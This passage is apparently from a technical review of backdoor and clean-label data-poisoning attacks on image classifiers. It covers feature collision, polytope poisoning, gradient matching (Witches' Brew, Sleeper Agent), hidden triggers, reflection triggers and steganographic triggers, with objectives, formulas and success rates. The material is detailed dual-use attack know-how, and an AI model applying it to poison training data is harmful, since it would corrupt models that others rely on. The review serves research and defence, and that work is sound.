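Seddik and Seddik tested the budget curve on pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4 for all three pairs. The researchers measured the mean and spread of each pair of classes, then drew 10,000 artificial points from normal distributions with those values, so the classifiers were never given real images. The test confirms that the formulas hold for finite samples with 1% to 36% of the source class poisoned, but it provides little evidence about the actual shape of image data.

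They also report success rates at fixed trigger strengths. The percentages below are for attacks that poison 1% of the source class, with learned features first and fixed features second.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, strength 1 | Attack success, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97 / 85 | 97 / 15 | 100 / 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97 / 94 | 95 / 7 | 99 / 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71 / 66 | 53 / 33 | 99 / 42 |

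Poisoning barely changed clean accuracy in any case. The gap in attack success is large, but the theory also predicts the same clean accuracy with fixed and learned features, and on MNIST they differ by 12 points. The two classifiers must therefore differ in something besides the trigger detector, and that difference may explain part of the gap in attack success. The 33% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 also barely counts as an attack, since a classifier with 66% clean accuracy already misclassifies about a third of its inputs.

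In another test, a neural network that learned its features could be poisoned with a weaker trigger than the same network with frozen features, at every poisoning rate. This is the most relevant evidence for real networks, but the paper doesn't give the network's design or size.

### A strong feature or spare capacity?

Seddik and Seddik cite two older explanations. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just an unusually strong feature. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the network more likely to answer "cat". ImageNet contains such a trigger even without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a network answer "tennis ball". Features that predict the label without being part of the object are called spurious.

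To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues let $g(k)$ be the network's average margin in favour of the label on images with a feature, when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

In one experiment, researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the set. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of poisoned examples, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. The researchers then tested in eight settings whether the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned images from clean ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, seven settings scored 97 or more. The eighth, with 5% poison, scored 61 because the networks had already learned the trigger so well that further examples added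 nothing. Using smaller random subsets raised that score to 99.

Li and Liu object that a trigger and a spurious feature are essentially different. An image with a spurious feature has a correct label, and such features may occur throughout the data. A dirty-label attacker puts the trigger on a few images from outside the target class and labels them falsely. This difference matters for the mechanism because, in Li and Liu's analysis, the false labels keep the natural features from outweighing the trigger later. But it does not undermine the broader point that training handles a planted pattern and a natural one in the same way.

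Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, look instead at what a classifier has room to learn. They assume that a given design can produce a classifier, $h^*$, that labels everything correctly. The design can memorise $k$ separate groups of inputs that never occur in clean data if, for any labels assigned to those groups, it can produce a classifier that gives those labels and still agrees with $h^*$ on clean data. The largest such $k$ is the *memorization capacity*. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggered inputs that the attacker can make. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

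In MNIST, for example, clean digits are dark in the corner, so they don't constrain a linear classifier's weights there and the attacker can use them. In general, if the inputs have $d$ numbers but the clean data vary in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. When $d is large enough, even a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The capacity can also be zero, for example when a linear classifier's boundary has to pass through the origin and clean data fill the whole region around it, because any tilt of the boundary then misclassifies some clean inputs.

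Spare capacity explains why a network can learn a backdoor without giving up its normal task. In Li and Liu's experiments, the feature vectors of poisoned images did not cluster with those of genuine images of the target class, which is consistent with Manoj and Blum's view that the network learns two classifiers in one. But capacity alone does not predict whether a network will learn the backdoor, or explain why a trigger at 25% strength fails on MNIST and one at 50% succeeds. Feature strength distinguishes these two triggers, although researchers can measure it only by training many networks on the poisoned data.

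The theories also disagree about how much poison an attack needs. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the number of clean ones. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the same number of poisoned examples in a set 100 times larger requires a trigger 3.2 times stronger, so the model only partly accounts for the language-model result that prompted it. The difference comes from their assumptions about training. Manoj and Blum's learner fits every training example, including the poisoned ones, however rare they are. Seddik and Seddik's single neuron can't fit them all, so training produces a compromise in which each example counts equally. Manoj and Blum's assumption is more realistic here because large networks often fit their training sets almost perfectly, and Li and Liu's fairly stable counts of 80 to 200 images also support it. However, the number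 in Manoj and Blum's theorem isn't a useful forecast, because it grows with the flexibility of the classifier and would be far above 200 for a network with millions of weights.

### What the simplified models leave out

All the calculations above are for two classes, and none covers a deep network, which builds up features over many layers. Li and Liu train one layer of filters, and Seddik and Seddik train one neuron with unlimited data. Both also assume that the attacker adds a fixed trigger to the input in the same way every time, but real attacks vary more. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) compares six attacks by tracking mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, during training. Poisoned examples followed a different course from clean classes at certain phases, and that course differed between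 attacks, so a single growth equation can't describe all six.

The label-only attack FLIP is even harder to explain. No training image contains its trigger, so an explanation based on a pattern repeated during training does not cover it.

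## How can poisoned images carry correct labels?

Clean-label poisoning is simplest when the attacker wants only one image misclassified. Some clean-label backdoors later reused the methods developed for these targeted attacks.

### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish, the target image $t$, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, the base image $b$, and changes its pixels slightly so that its feature vector lands next to that of the fish. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call this a feature collision and compute the poison $p$ as

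$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in feature space, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The calculation starts from the base image and repeats two steps. The attacker first moves the pixels a little way in the direction that most reduces the feature distance, which gives a picture $\hat{x}$, and then pulls that picture back towards the base image:

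$$x = \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the first step. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25, the new picture is 80% $\hat{x}$ and 20% original dog. The finished poison still looks like the dog, so a human checker labels it "dog".

The victim then takes a network that somebody else has trained and retrains only its last layer. The feature vectors therefore stay where the attacker put them. The last layer chooses between dog and fish with a weighted sum, $w^\top f(x) + c$, and a positive total means "dog". The totals for the poison and the target can differ by at most

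$$|w^\top f(p) - w^\top f(t)| \le \|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|$$

If training pushes the poison's total above this limit, the target's total is positive too, and the network classifies the fish as a dog.

One poisoned image is therefore enough if the last layer fits it. Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a public network trained on ImageNet, and retrained its last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. The layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every label. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and it succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible for this kind of attack. The attacker also needs the exact weights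 of the pretrained network, which is realistic if the victim downloads a public one.

The single-poison attack failed when every layer of a small network was retrained on CIFAR-10. The poison's collision with the target in feature space had exploited flaws in the early filters, and training on the correctly labelled poison corrected those flaws. The poison's feature vector moved back among those of the base class, while the target's stayed in its own class.

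To prevent this, the researchers made about 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% strength. The network could no longer easily find features that separated the target from all the poisons, so the target moved into the base class with them. With birds as targets and dogs as bases, the attack succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials (standard error about nine points). It worked more often on unusual targets, succeeding on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

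Fifty images are only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set, but blending makes the poison easier to spot. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their frog images blended with a faint aeroplane do not look clean. Their network started from trained weights, so the experiment did not cover training from scratch.

### Surrounding the target

A collision holds only in the feature space for which the attacker computed it, and another network arranges the same pictures differently. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore place several poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$ around the target, so that its feature vector is a weighted average of theirs:

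$$f(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j} c_j = 1$$

All the possible weighted averages of the poisons form a convex polytope, a solid whose corners are poisons. The last layer's total for a weighted average of several points is the same weighted average of its totals for those points. If every poison has a positive total for the base class, a target inside the polytope must have one too, even if none of the poisons is close to it.

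The attacker does not know the victim's network, so the poisons have to surround the target in the feature spaces of $m$ surrogate models at once:

$$\min\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_j c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

The attack limits the change to each pixel instead of using the earlier penalty. The weights $c$ can differ between surrogates, so the target can lie anywhere inside each polytope. This looser condition also leaves fewer visible traces of the target in the poisons.

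Zhu and colleagues tested the polytope attack on networks pretrained on CIFAR-10. The victim fine-tuned on 500 images, including five poisoned ships, and the attacker wanted a particular frog classified as a ship. They tried 50 frogs and prepared the poison on 18 surrogate networks of six designs. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the success rate of feature collision never exceeded 50% on any of eight victim designs, two of which were not among the surrogates. The polytope attack came close to 50% or exceeded it on most of them.

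The polytope attack almost always failed when the victim retrained every layer. Surrounding the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% for designs that were among the surrogates, but the attack still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, which was not.

A successor, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), tries to put the target at the centre of the poisons instead of anywhere inside the polytope. It reports a success rate about 50% higher for some victim networks and describes the earlier algorithm as very slow.

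### Matching the gradient

Both methods depend on a feature space that training from scratch rebuilds. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, work with the training steps instead. At each step, the victim moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient $g$, a list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each weight. If the attacker could add the target image with the false label $y^{adv}$, it would contribute the gradient

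$$g_{adv} = \nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{adv}\big)$$

A clean-label attacker cannot do that, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. For a small step of size $\alpha$, the loss that the attacker wants to reduce changes by about

$$-\alpha\, g_{adv}^\top g = -\alpha\,\|g_{adv}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients. Whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, the victim's own training step moves the target towards the false label. The attacker therefore chooses alterations $\Delta_i$ to $P$ images that minimise

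$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_{adv}^\top\, \sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i}{\|g_{adv}\|\,\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i\big\|}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles. The attacker calculates it for a single trained surrogate, but the victim's weights pass through many other values during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, but alignment at one set of weights does not guarantee alignment at others. In a poisoned run they measured, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean run it became negative.

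Victims usually train on randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of each image, a practice called data augmentation. Augmentation cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poison.

The researchers also compared the main methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The attacker could alter 1% of the training set and change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, feature collision in 1.25% and the Bullseye objective in 3.75%. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates a few of the victim's training steps, succeeded in 42.5%. Feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of attempts on a six-layer network with a colour-change limit of 32, so it can work on some networks trained from scratch.

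Gradient matching also needs little enough computation to be practical on ImageNet, because each step uses only the poisoned images and one pretrained network. Geiping and colleagues needed less than four hours on a graphics processor and estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days. They tested ten target images, training one ResNet-18 from scratch for each, with 0.05% of the training set poisoned and a pixel limit of 8. The network gave the attacker's answer in eight of the ten attempts (80%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

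They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a network of undisclosed design. They wanted the network to classify one target image, an otter, as a Labrador retriever. Even with 0.1% of the set poisoned and pixel values changed by up to 32, "Labrador retriever" was the top answer in only one of five training runs, though it was among the top five in all of them.

### A small share of the set can be half a class

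In these experiments, every poisoned image came from a single class, so the share of the whole set understates how much of that class the attacker had to alter. The conversion is

$$\text{rate for the class} = \text{rate for the whole set} \times \frac{\text{images in the set}}{\text{images in the class}}$$

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with an average of about 1,281 training images each. Poisoning 0.05% of the training set means altering 641 images, half of an average class. At 0.1%, the attacker has to alter about as many images as the whole class contains. To get an otter classified as a Labrador, an attacker would have to supply half or more of the Labrador pictures, which is far harder than planting one picture in every 2,000.

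The five ships in Zhu and colleagues' 500 fine-tuning images were 1% of the set but 10% of the 50 ships.

### Making the natural features harder to use

The obvious way to create a clean-label backdoor is to stamp the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Even when they stamped a quarter of the target class (2.5% of the training set), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

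The attack fails because images that the network already fits well have little effect on training. The network can recognise a stamped bird by its beak and wings, so learning the stamp would barely reduce its error. A stamped truck labelled "bird" would have a strong effect on training.

Turner and colleagues therefore make the bird harder to recognise before they add the trigger. One method uses a generative adversarial network, a program that turns short lists of numbers into realistic pictures. They find one list that approximately reproduces the bird and another that approximately reproduces a picture from a different class, then mix the two lists and generate a picture from the mixture.

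The other method, which worked better, adds adversarial noise. With a surrogate model, the attacker looks for the altered picture that has the highest loss under its correct label $y$:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x', y; \theta)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ was 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 colour values. Spread evenly, that is about 5.4 brightness levels per value. A human checker still sees a bird, but the network recognises one less easily and relies on the trigger.

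With 75 such images, 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly change. When the trigger was removed from the poisoned training images, the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training, which supports the explanation that the network was relying on the trigger.

This first version used a conspicuous black-and-white corner pattern and no data augmentation. Augmenting the data by cropping and mirroring images made a trigger in one corner almost useless, so the researchers put it in all four corners. They also made it fainter, changing pixels by 16 brightness levels. The fainter version needed at least 300 poisoned images, which is 6% of the target class or 0.6% of the training set. Whenever it succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing the trigger at full strength after training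 raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

### A faint signal across one class

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, skip the surrogate and the noise. They spread a weak signal over the whole picture and poison a larger share of the class. For road signs from GTSRB, they add the same wave to every row of pixels:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

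Here $i$ is the row, $j$ the column and $m$ the number of columns. With $f = 6$ and $\Delta = 20$, six faint light and dark bands run down the picture, and no pixel value changes by more than 20 levels. For MNIST digits, the pattern is a ramp, $v(i,j) = j\Delta/m$, which gradually brightens the background from left to right.

The table gives the attack success rates on MNIST, in per cent. The ramp had a strength of 30 in the training images. In each cell, the first figure is for a ramp strength of 30 in the test images and the second is for a strength of 80.

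| Share of target class poisoned (whole set) | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (2%) | 77 / 93 | 23 / 44 | 28 / 55 | 67 / 89 |
| 30% (3%) | 71 / 92 | 67 / 90 | 49 / 87 | 73 / 92 |
| 40% (4%) | 85 / 97 | 69 / 92 | 70 / 90 | 91 / 99 |

The target digit matters as much as the amount of poison. With 20% poison and the weaker ramp, the attack's success rate is 77% for one target digit and 23% for another. Barni and colleagues report that the attack weakens rapidly below 20%.

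The road-sign experiment used 16 classes of about 1,000 training images each and poisoned 20% of the target class, which is about 200 images or 1.25% of the training set. Depending on the target sign, the attack's success rate was 26% to 73% with the weakest test signal and 78% to 93% with the strongest. Each rate is an average over only the seven source classes, out of 15, on which the attack worked best, so the average over all 15 must be lower. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% in every class.

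Even so, the attack is practical for someone who knows nothing about the victim's network, since it needs only a formula and access to enough pictures of one class. It can work where Turner and colleagues' stamp on 25% of a class failed, because its signal covers the whole picture and the attacker can strengthen it after training. MNIST's dark, nearly uniform background also makes a ramp easy for a network to detect.

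### Keeping the trigger out of the training images

All these backdoors still put the trigger in the training set, where a careful reviewer might find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapt feature collision to avoid this. They take a picture $b$ from the target class and a picture from a source class with the trigger patch pasted on it, $\tilde{s}$. The poison $z$ looks like the first and has nearly the same feature vector as the second:

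$$\min_z\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-b\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$, usually 16, applies to each colour value separately. A collision with one patched picture would work only for that picture and that position of the patch, so the researchers draw new source pictures in each round and paste the patch at random positions. They then pair each poison with a nearby patched picture in feature space and move the poison a little closer to it. The finished poisons are spread over the region where patched pictures lie. When the victim trains the last layer to assign the poisons to the target class, the layer also assigns most patched pictures to that class.

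The experiments used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. Adding 100 poisons to 800 clean pictures of the target class made poison 11% of that class and about 6% of the two-class training set. Accuracy on patched source pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, which in a two-class task means an attack success rate of 56.3%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.3% to 98.2%. A BadNets attack with the same number of poisons, a visible patch and false labels was only slightly more effective, reducing accuracy on patched source pictures to 42.4%.

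More classes made the attack by Saha and colleagues harder. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the network classified 69.3% of patched pictures from one chosen source class as the target class, but only 30.7% when the pictures could come from any class. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one source class, the figure was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63.4% with 1,000.

All these results depend on a network whose early layers stay fixed. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) removed that condition by using gradient matching. Its $g_{adv}$ is the average loss gradient over patched source-class pictures labelled as the target class. The attacker alters correctly labelled target-class pictures so that their gradient matches $g_{adv}$, and the patch itself never enters the training set.

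Two additions to basic gradient matching made the attack more successful. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, since those influence training most, and pauses several times to retrain the surrogate on the current poison. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images poisoned (1% of the training set) and each pixel changed by at most 16, basic gradient matching had an attack success rate of 34%. Adding only the image selection raised it to 63%, adding only the retraining raised it to 59%, and adding both raised it to 85%. The full method's rate fell to 25% with 50 poisoned images, and to 37% with 500 images and a pixel limit of 8.

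Souri and colleagues also tested the two older attacks on networks trained from scratch. Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack had an average success rate of 4.1% and Turner and colleagues' attack 3.7%, compared with 80% for Sleeper Agent. The test put Turner and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage, because its trigger had to be fainter than in their main experiments to meet the pixel limit, but it shows that the hidden-trigger attack depends on fine-tuning.

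Sleeper Agent has limits too. On ImageNet, its success rate was 44% with 0.05% of the training set poisoned, again about half a class, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker prepared the poison on a single ResNet-18 and the victim used another design, the attack worked on only about 30% of patched images. Using four surrogate models of two designs raised this to 58%. Souri and colleagues also report that success ranges from almost complete to very low, depending on the choice of classes.

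### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also look for pictures that are already hard to recognise. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing measure, the forgetting event. The attacker trains a surrogate model, counts how often each picture of the target class goes from a correct answer to a wrong one during training, and poisons the pictures with the highest counts.

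The researchers, at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, also consider which wrong classes the surrogate chooses. They give less weight to mistakes that are common across the target class, which favours pictures that the surrogate confuses with a wider range of classes. If $N_m(x)$ is the number of times the surrogate misclassifies picture $x$ as class $m$, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_m w_m\, N_m(x)$$

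where $w_m$ is smaller for the more frequent mistakes. They tried four formulas for $w_m$. The table compares the methods with two triggers on correctly labelled pictures, a stamped patch and a pattern blended into the whole picture. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the patch first and the blended pattern second, in per cent.

| Choice of images | CIFAR-10, 1% of set (10% of class) | CIFAR-100, 0.2% of set (20% of class) | CIFAR-100, 0.5% of set (50% of class) |
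|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 / 53.4 | 7.5 / 40.5 | 51.5 / 65.6 |
| Highest loss | 52.7 / 59.4 | 17.8 / 46.6 | 71.0 / 70.4 |
| Most forgetting events | 71.7 / 71.1 | 59.4 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 73.3 |
| New score, best formula | 82.1 / 84.9 | 80.5 / 73.5 | 85.1 / 77.5 |

In CIFAR-100, each class has 500 of the 50,000 training images, so a clean-label attacker who poisons an entire class changes only 1% of the training set. Carefully choosing which images to poison helps most when the attacker can poison only a few, and it makes less difference once half the class is poisoned.

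Most of the improvement over random choice comes from counting forgetting events. The further gain from the new score is less certain because the last row shows the best of four formulas for each case, and an attacker would have to know in advance which one to use. With the patch on CIFAR-10, one formula gave 68.7%, below the 71.7% for forgetting events alone. Only comparisons within one experiment are reliable because the baseline also changes between experiments. For the patch at a rate of 1%, the unimproved attack reaches 37.2% in one of the paper's tables and 20.5% in another.

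Wu and colleagues also combined their score with Narcissus, an existing clean-label attack with a hard-to-see trigger. Poisoning two CIFAR-10 images (0.004% of the training set and 0.04% of their class) gave an attack success rate of 96.1%.

Choosing which pictures to poison can also make a trigger less visible. A black patch is hard to notice in a picture whose corner is already dark, so Wu and colleagues look for pictures that the trigger changes least. They also shift some of a blended pattern's strength from green to blue, because human eyes are less sensitive to blue. In the experiment with the 20.5% baseline, the patch reached 86.2% when they combined the new score with a colour-adjusted trigger. Also requiring the pictures to hide the patch lowered the rate to 77.7%, because the pictures that hide a trigger best are not always the hardest to recognise.

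## How have Chinese research groups hidden the trigger?

Researchers in China publish on backdoors both in Chinese journals and in English-language conference papers. The papers presenting the main attacks below all have a first author at a university in mainland China, and several have co-authors in Australia, Hong Kong or the United States.

Chinese surveys sort such attacks in different ways. Chen Jinyin and colleagues published one such survey in 2020. In *Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning Research* (*Journal of Software*), Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) group attacks by whether the attacker can control the whole process, modify a model, or only poison data.

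In *Survey of Deep Learning Backdoor Attack on Image Data* (*Computer Engineering*, 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues use seven aspects instead: triggers, fusion strategies, target categories, changes to the model's structure, changes to its weights, code poisoning and data sorting. The first three describe the poisoned examples: what the trigger looks like, how the attacker merges it with a picture, and which class it leads to. The next three don't involve the data. Data sorting does, but there the attacker changes the order in which training examples reach the network, which requires some control over training.

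The first scheme is more useful for judging a hidden trigger, because an attacker who also runs the training can force the network to learn a very faint pattern, while one who only poisons the data can only hope that the network learns it during ordinary training.

### Reflections in a window

*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), by a team led from Beihang University in Beijing, describes Refool, an attack whose triggers are reflections like those often seen faintly in photographs taken through glass. People are used to reflections, so the trigger can be visible as long as it looks ordinary. The attack is clean-label because the attacker adds reflections only to pictures that already belong to the target class, and the victim does all the training.

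The altered picture is

$$x' = x + r \otimes h$$

where $r$ is the picture to be reflected and $\otimes$ is the sliding weighted sum that a network's filters also compute. The small block of weights $h$ determines what kind of reflection appears:

- If both scenes are in focus, $h$ is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4, which dims the reflection. At 0.2, a reflected pixel of brightness 150 adds 30 levels to the original.
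- If the reflected scene is out of focus, $h$ blurs it.
- Thick glass reflects twice, so $h$ produces two faint copies a few pixels apart.

Some photographs make much better reflections than others. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from PascalVOC, a public image collection, and added 200 of them, chosen at random, to training images as reflections. They trained their own network on the results and counted how many test images each reflection made the network assign to the target class. They used the 200 highest-scoring photographs in the next round, giving untried photographs the median score so that these could also be selected. Nine rounds were enough to find effective reflections. The researchers ran this search only once, on German road signs, and used the same 200 reflections against every other dataset, so an attacker can choose the reflections without seeing the victim's data.

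In each experiment they poisoned 20% of the target class. The counts of poisoned images below are approximate.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images (share of whole set) | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy, poisoned / unpoisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs (part of GTSRB) | 13 | 151 (3.16%) | 91.7 | 86.3 / 87.4 |
| Belgian road signs | 11 | 82 (2.31%) | 85.7 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
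| Chinese road signs | 22 | 18 (0.91%) | 91.7 | 95.0 / 97.1 |
| Faces of public figures | 60 | 30 (0.57%) | 81.3 | 91.1 / 91.3 |
| Part of ImageNet | 12 | 406 (3.27%) | 82.1 | 90.3 / 91.8 |

These are high success rates for clean-label poison. In the same tests, Barni and colleagues' wave pattern reached 52% to 73%, and Turner and colleagues' adversarial noise 46% to 79%. BadNets reached only 11% to 43%, far below its usual rate, which suggests that Liu and colleagues stamped its patch on correctly labelled pictures. All five datasets are small, however, and the loss of clean accuracy varies with the target class. With a different German road sign as the target, clean accuracy fell as low as 81.3%, six points below that of the unpoisoned network.

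Liu and colleagues measured how visible the trigger was using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 when two pictures are identical. Their mixture of reflections scored 0.828 on the German road signs. Blurred reflections changed the pictures least (0.896) and double reflections changed them most (0.786).

Liu and colleagues also ran reflection-removal software over the poisoned pictures. The attack still succeeded 85% of the time on the German road signs, but its success rate on the ImageNet pictures fell from 82% to 37%. They suggest that the natural noise in ImageNet photographs weakens every kind of trigger and that a stronger reflection would help, although it would also be easier to see.

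### A different trigger in every image

Refool uses a fixed set of reflections as triggers. Two other groups gave each image its own trigger, which hinders defenders who search for one pattern shared by all the poisoned images. Both groups based their methods on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside pictures.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) described an earlier attack of this kind, which wrote the trigger into the least significant bits of the pixel values. Changing the last bit moves a value by one level out of 255, which is invisible to people but also hard for networks to detect. When a rival group tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 14.9%, barely above the 10% that comes from correctly classifying images already in the target class.

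Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, train a network to do the hiding. Their team included researchers at the Ocean University of China, the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, and Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. An encoder receives a picture and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns the picture with faint noise added. A decoder then tries to read the text back from the noise. The two networks learn together by minimising

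$$L = 2.0\,L_{\text{pixel}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{feature}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{critic}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{text}}$$

The first three terms penalise visible change: differences in pixel values, differences in a trained network's feature maps, and anything that lets a third network, the critic, recognise an altered picture. The last term penalises mistakes in the decoded text.

The attacker then discards the decoder, passes some training images through the encoder and relabels them as the target class. The encoder adapts the noise to each image, but every poisoned image contains the same text in a form that a network can learn to detect. This shared signal replaces the white square used as the trigger in BadNets.

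Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of the time on photographs of 100 celebrities, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% still gave a success rate above 95%. The attacker supplies only data and doesn't need to know the victim's network. An encoder trained on faces worked almost as well on ImageNet pictures as one trained on ImageNet, so attackers can reuse it.

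Li and colleagues tested whether the triggers are specific to each picture by adding the noise computed for one picture to another. The success rate dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on the celebrity photographs, so there the noise behaves much like an ordinary shared trigger. They suspect that the faces, which they had aligned and cropped, are too similar to need different noise.

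Another weakness of faint noise is that many systems crop, resize or rotate pictures before classifying them, which can scramble a fine pattern. The outlines of objects survive such changes because they move with the objects. In *Poison Ink*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), a team led from the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, therefore hide a colour in the outlines.

They first run an edge detector over the picture $x$ and fill all the edges with one colour, a muted green in most experiments, to produce a coloured line drawing $p$. An injection network then merges the picture and the drawing into a poisoned picture $x'$ that should look like the original. A second network, the extractor $E$, has to recover the drawing from the poisoned picture and return a blank sheet $p_0$ for a clean one. Leaving out weighting factors, the two networks minimise

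$$\|x'-x\| + L_{\text{critic}} + \|E(x')-p\| + \|E(x)-p_0\|$$

A step between the two networks randomly crops, resizes, flips or rotates the poisoned picture, so the injection network has to hide the drawing in a way that survives these changes. Without that step, the attack success rate on resized pictures was 43.7%. When the researchers hid one fixed image instead of each picture's own edges, the rate was 13.4% even on pictures that had not been resized.

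With 10% of the training set poisoned and relabelled, Poison Ink had a success rate of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on 100 ImageNet classes. The SSIM scores were 0.996 and 0.992, respectively. Across several ways of transforming the test pictures, the success rates averaged 93.5% and 97.5%.

The averages depend on a favourable assumption about the victim. Zhang and colleagues say their attacker cannot influence training, but in these experiments the victim also trained on transformed copies of the poisoned pictures, so the network happened to learn a sturdier version of the trigger. Without those copies, the average on CIFAR-10 was 83.7%, and only 39.8% for pictures that had been shrunk and padded.

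Poison Ink also needs a lot of poison. The next table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over the same transformations.

| Share of training set poisoned | White patch (BadNets) | Blended pattern | Wave (Barni and colleagues) | Poison Ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.8 | 84.8 | 98.8 | 10.5 |
| 3% | 66.6 | 89.4 | 99.2 | 94.2 |
| 10% | 67.8 | 93.1 | 99.4 | 93.5 |

When 1% of the images are poisoned, Poison Ink fails completely, while all three visible triggers still work to some degree. This fits Seddik and Seddik's budget curve, in which a weaker trigger requires more poisoned images, although the jump between 1% and 3% is much more abrupt than their formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues raised the attack's success rate above 90% at the same 1% by controlling the training, which a data poisoner can't do. They either put poisoned images into every batch or trained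 the network on poisoned images first and clean ones afterwards.

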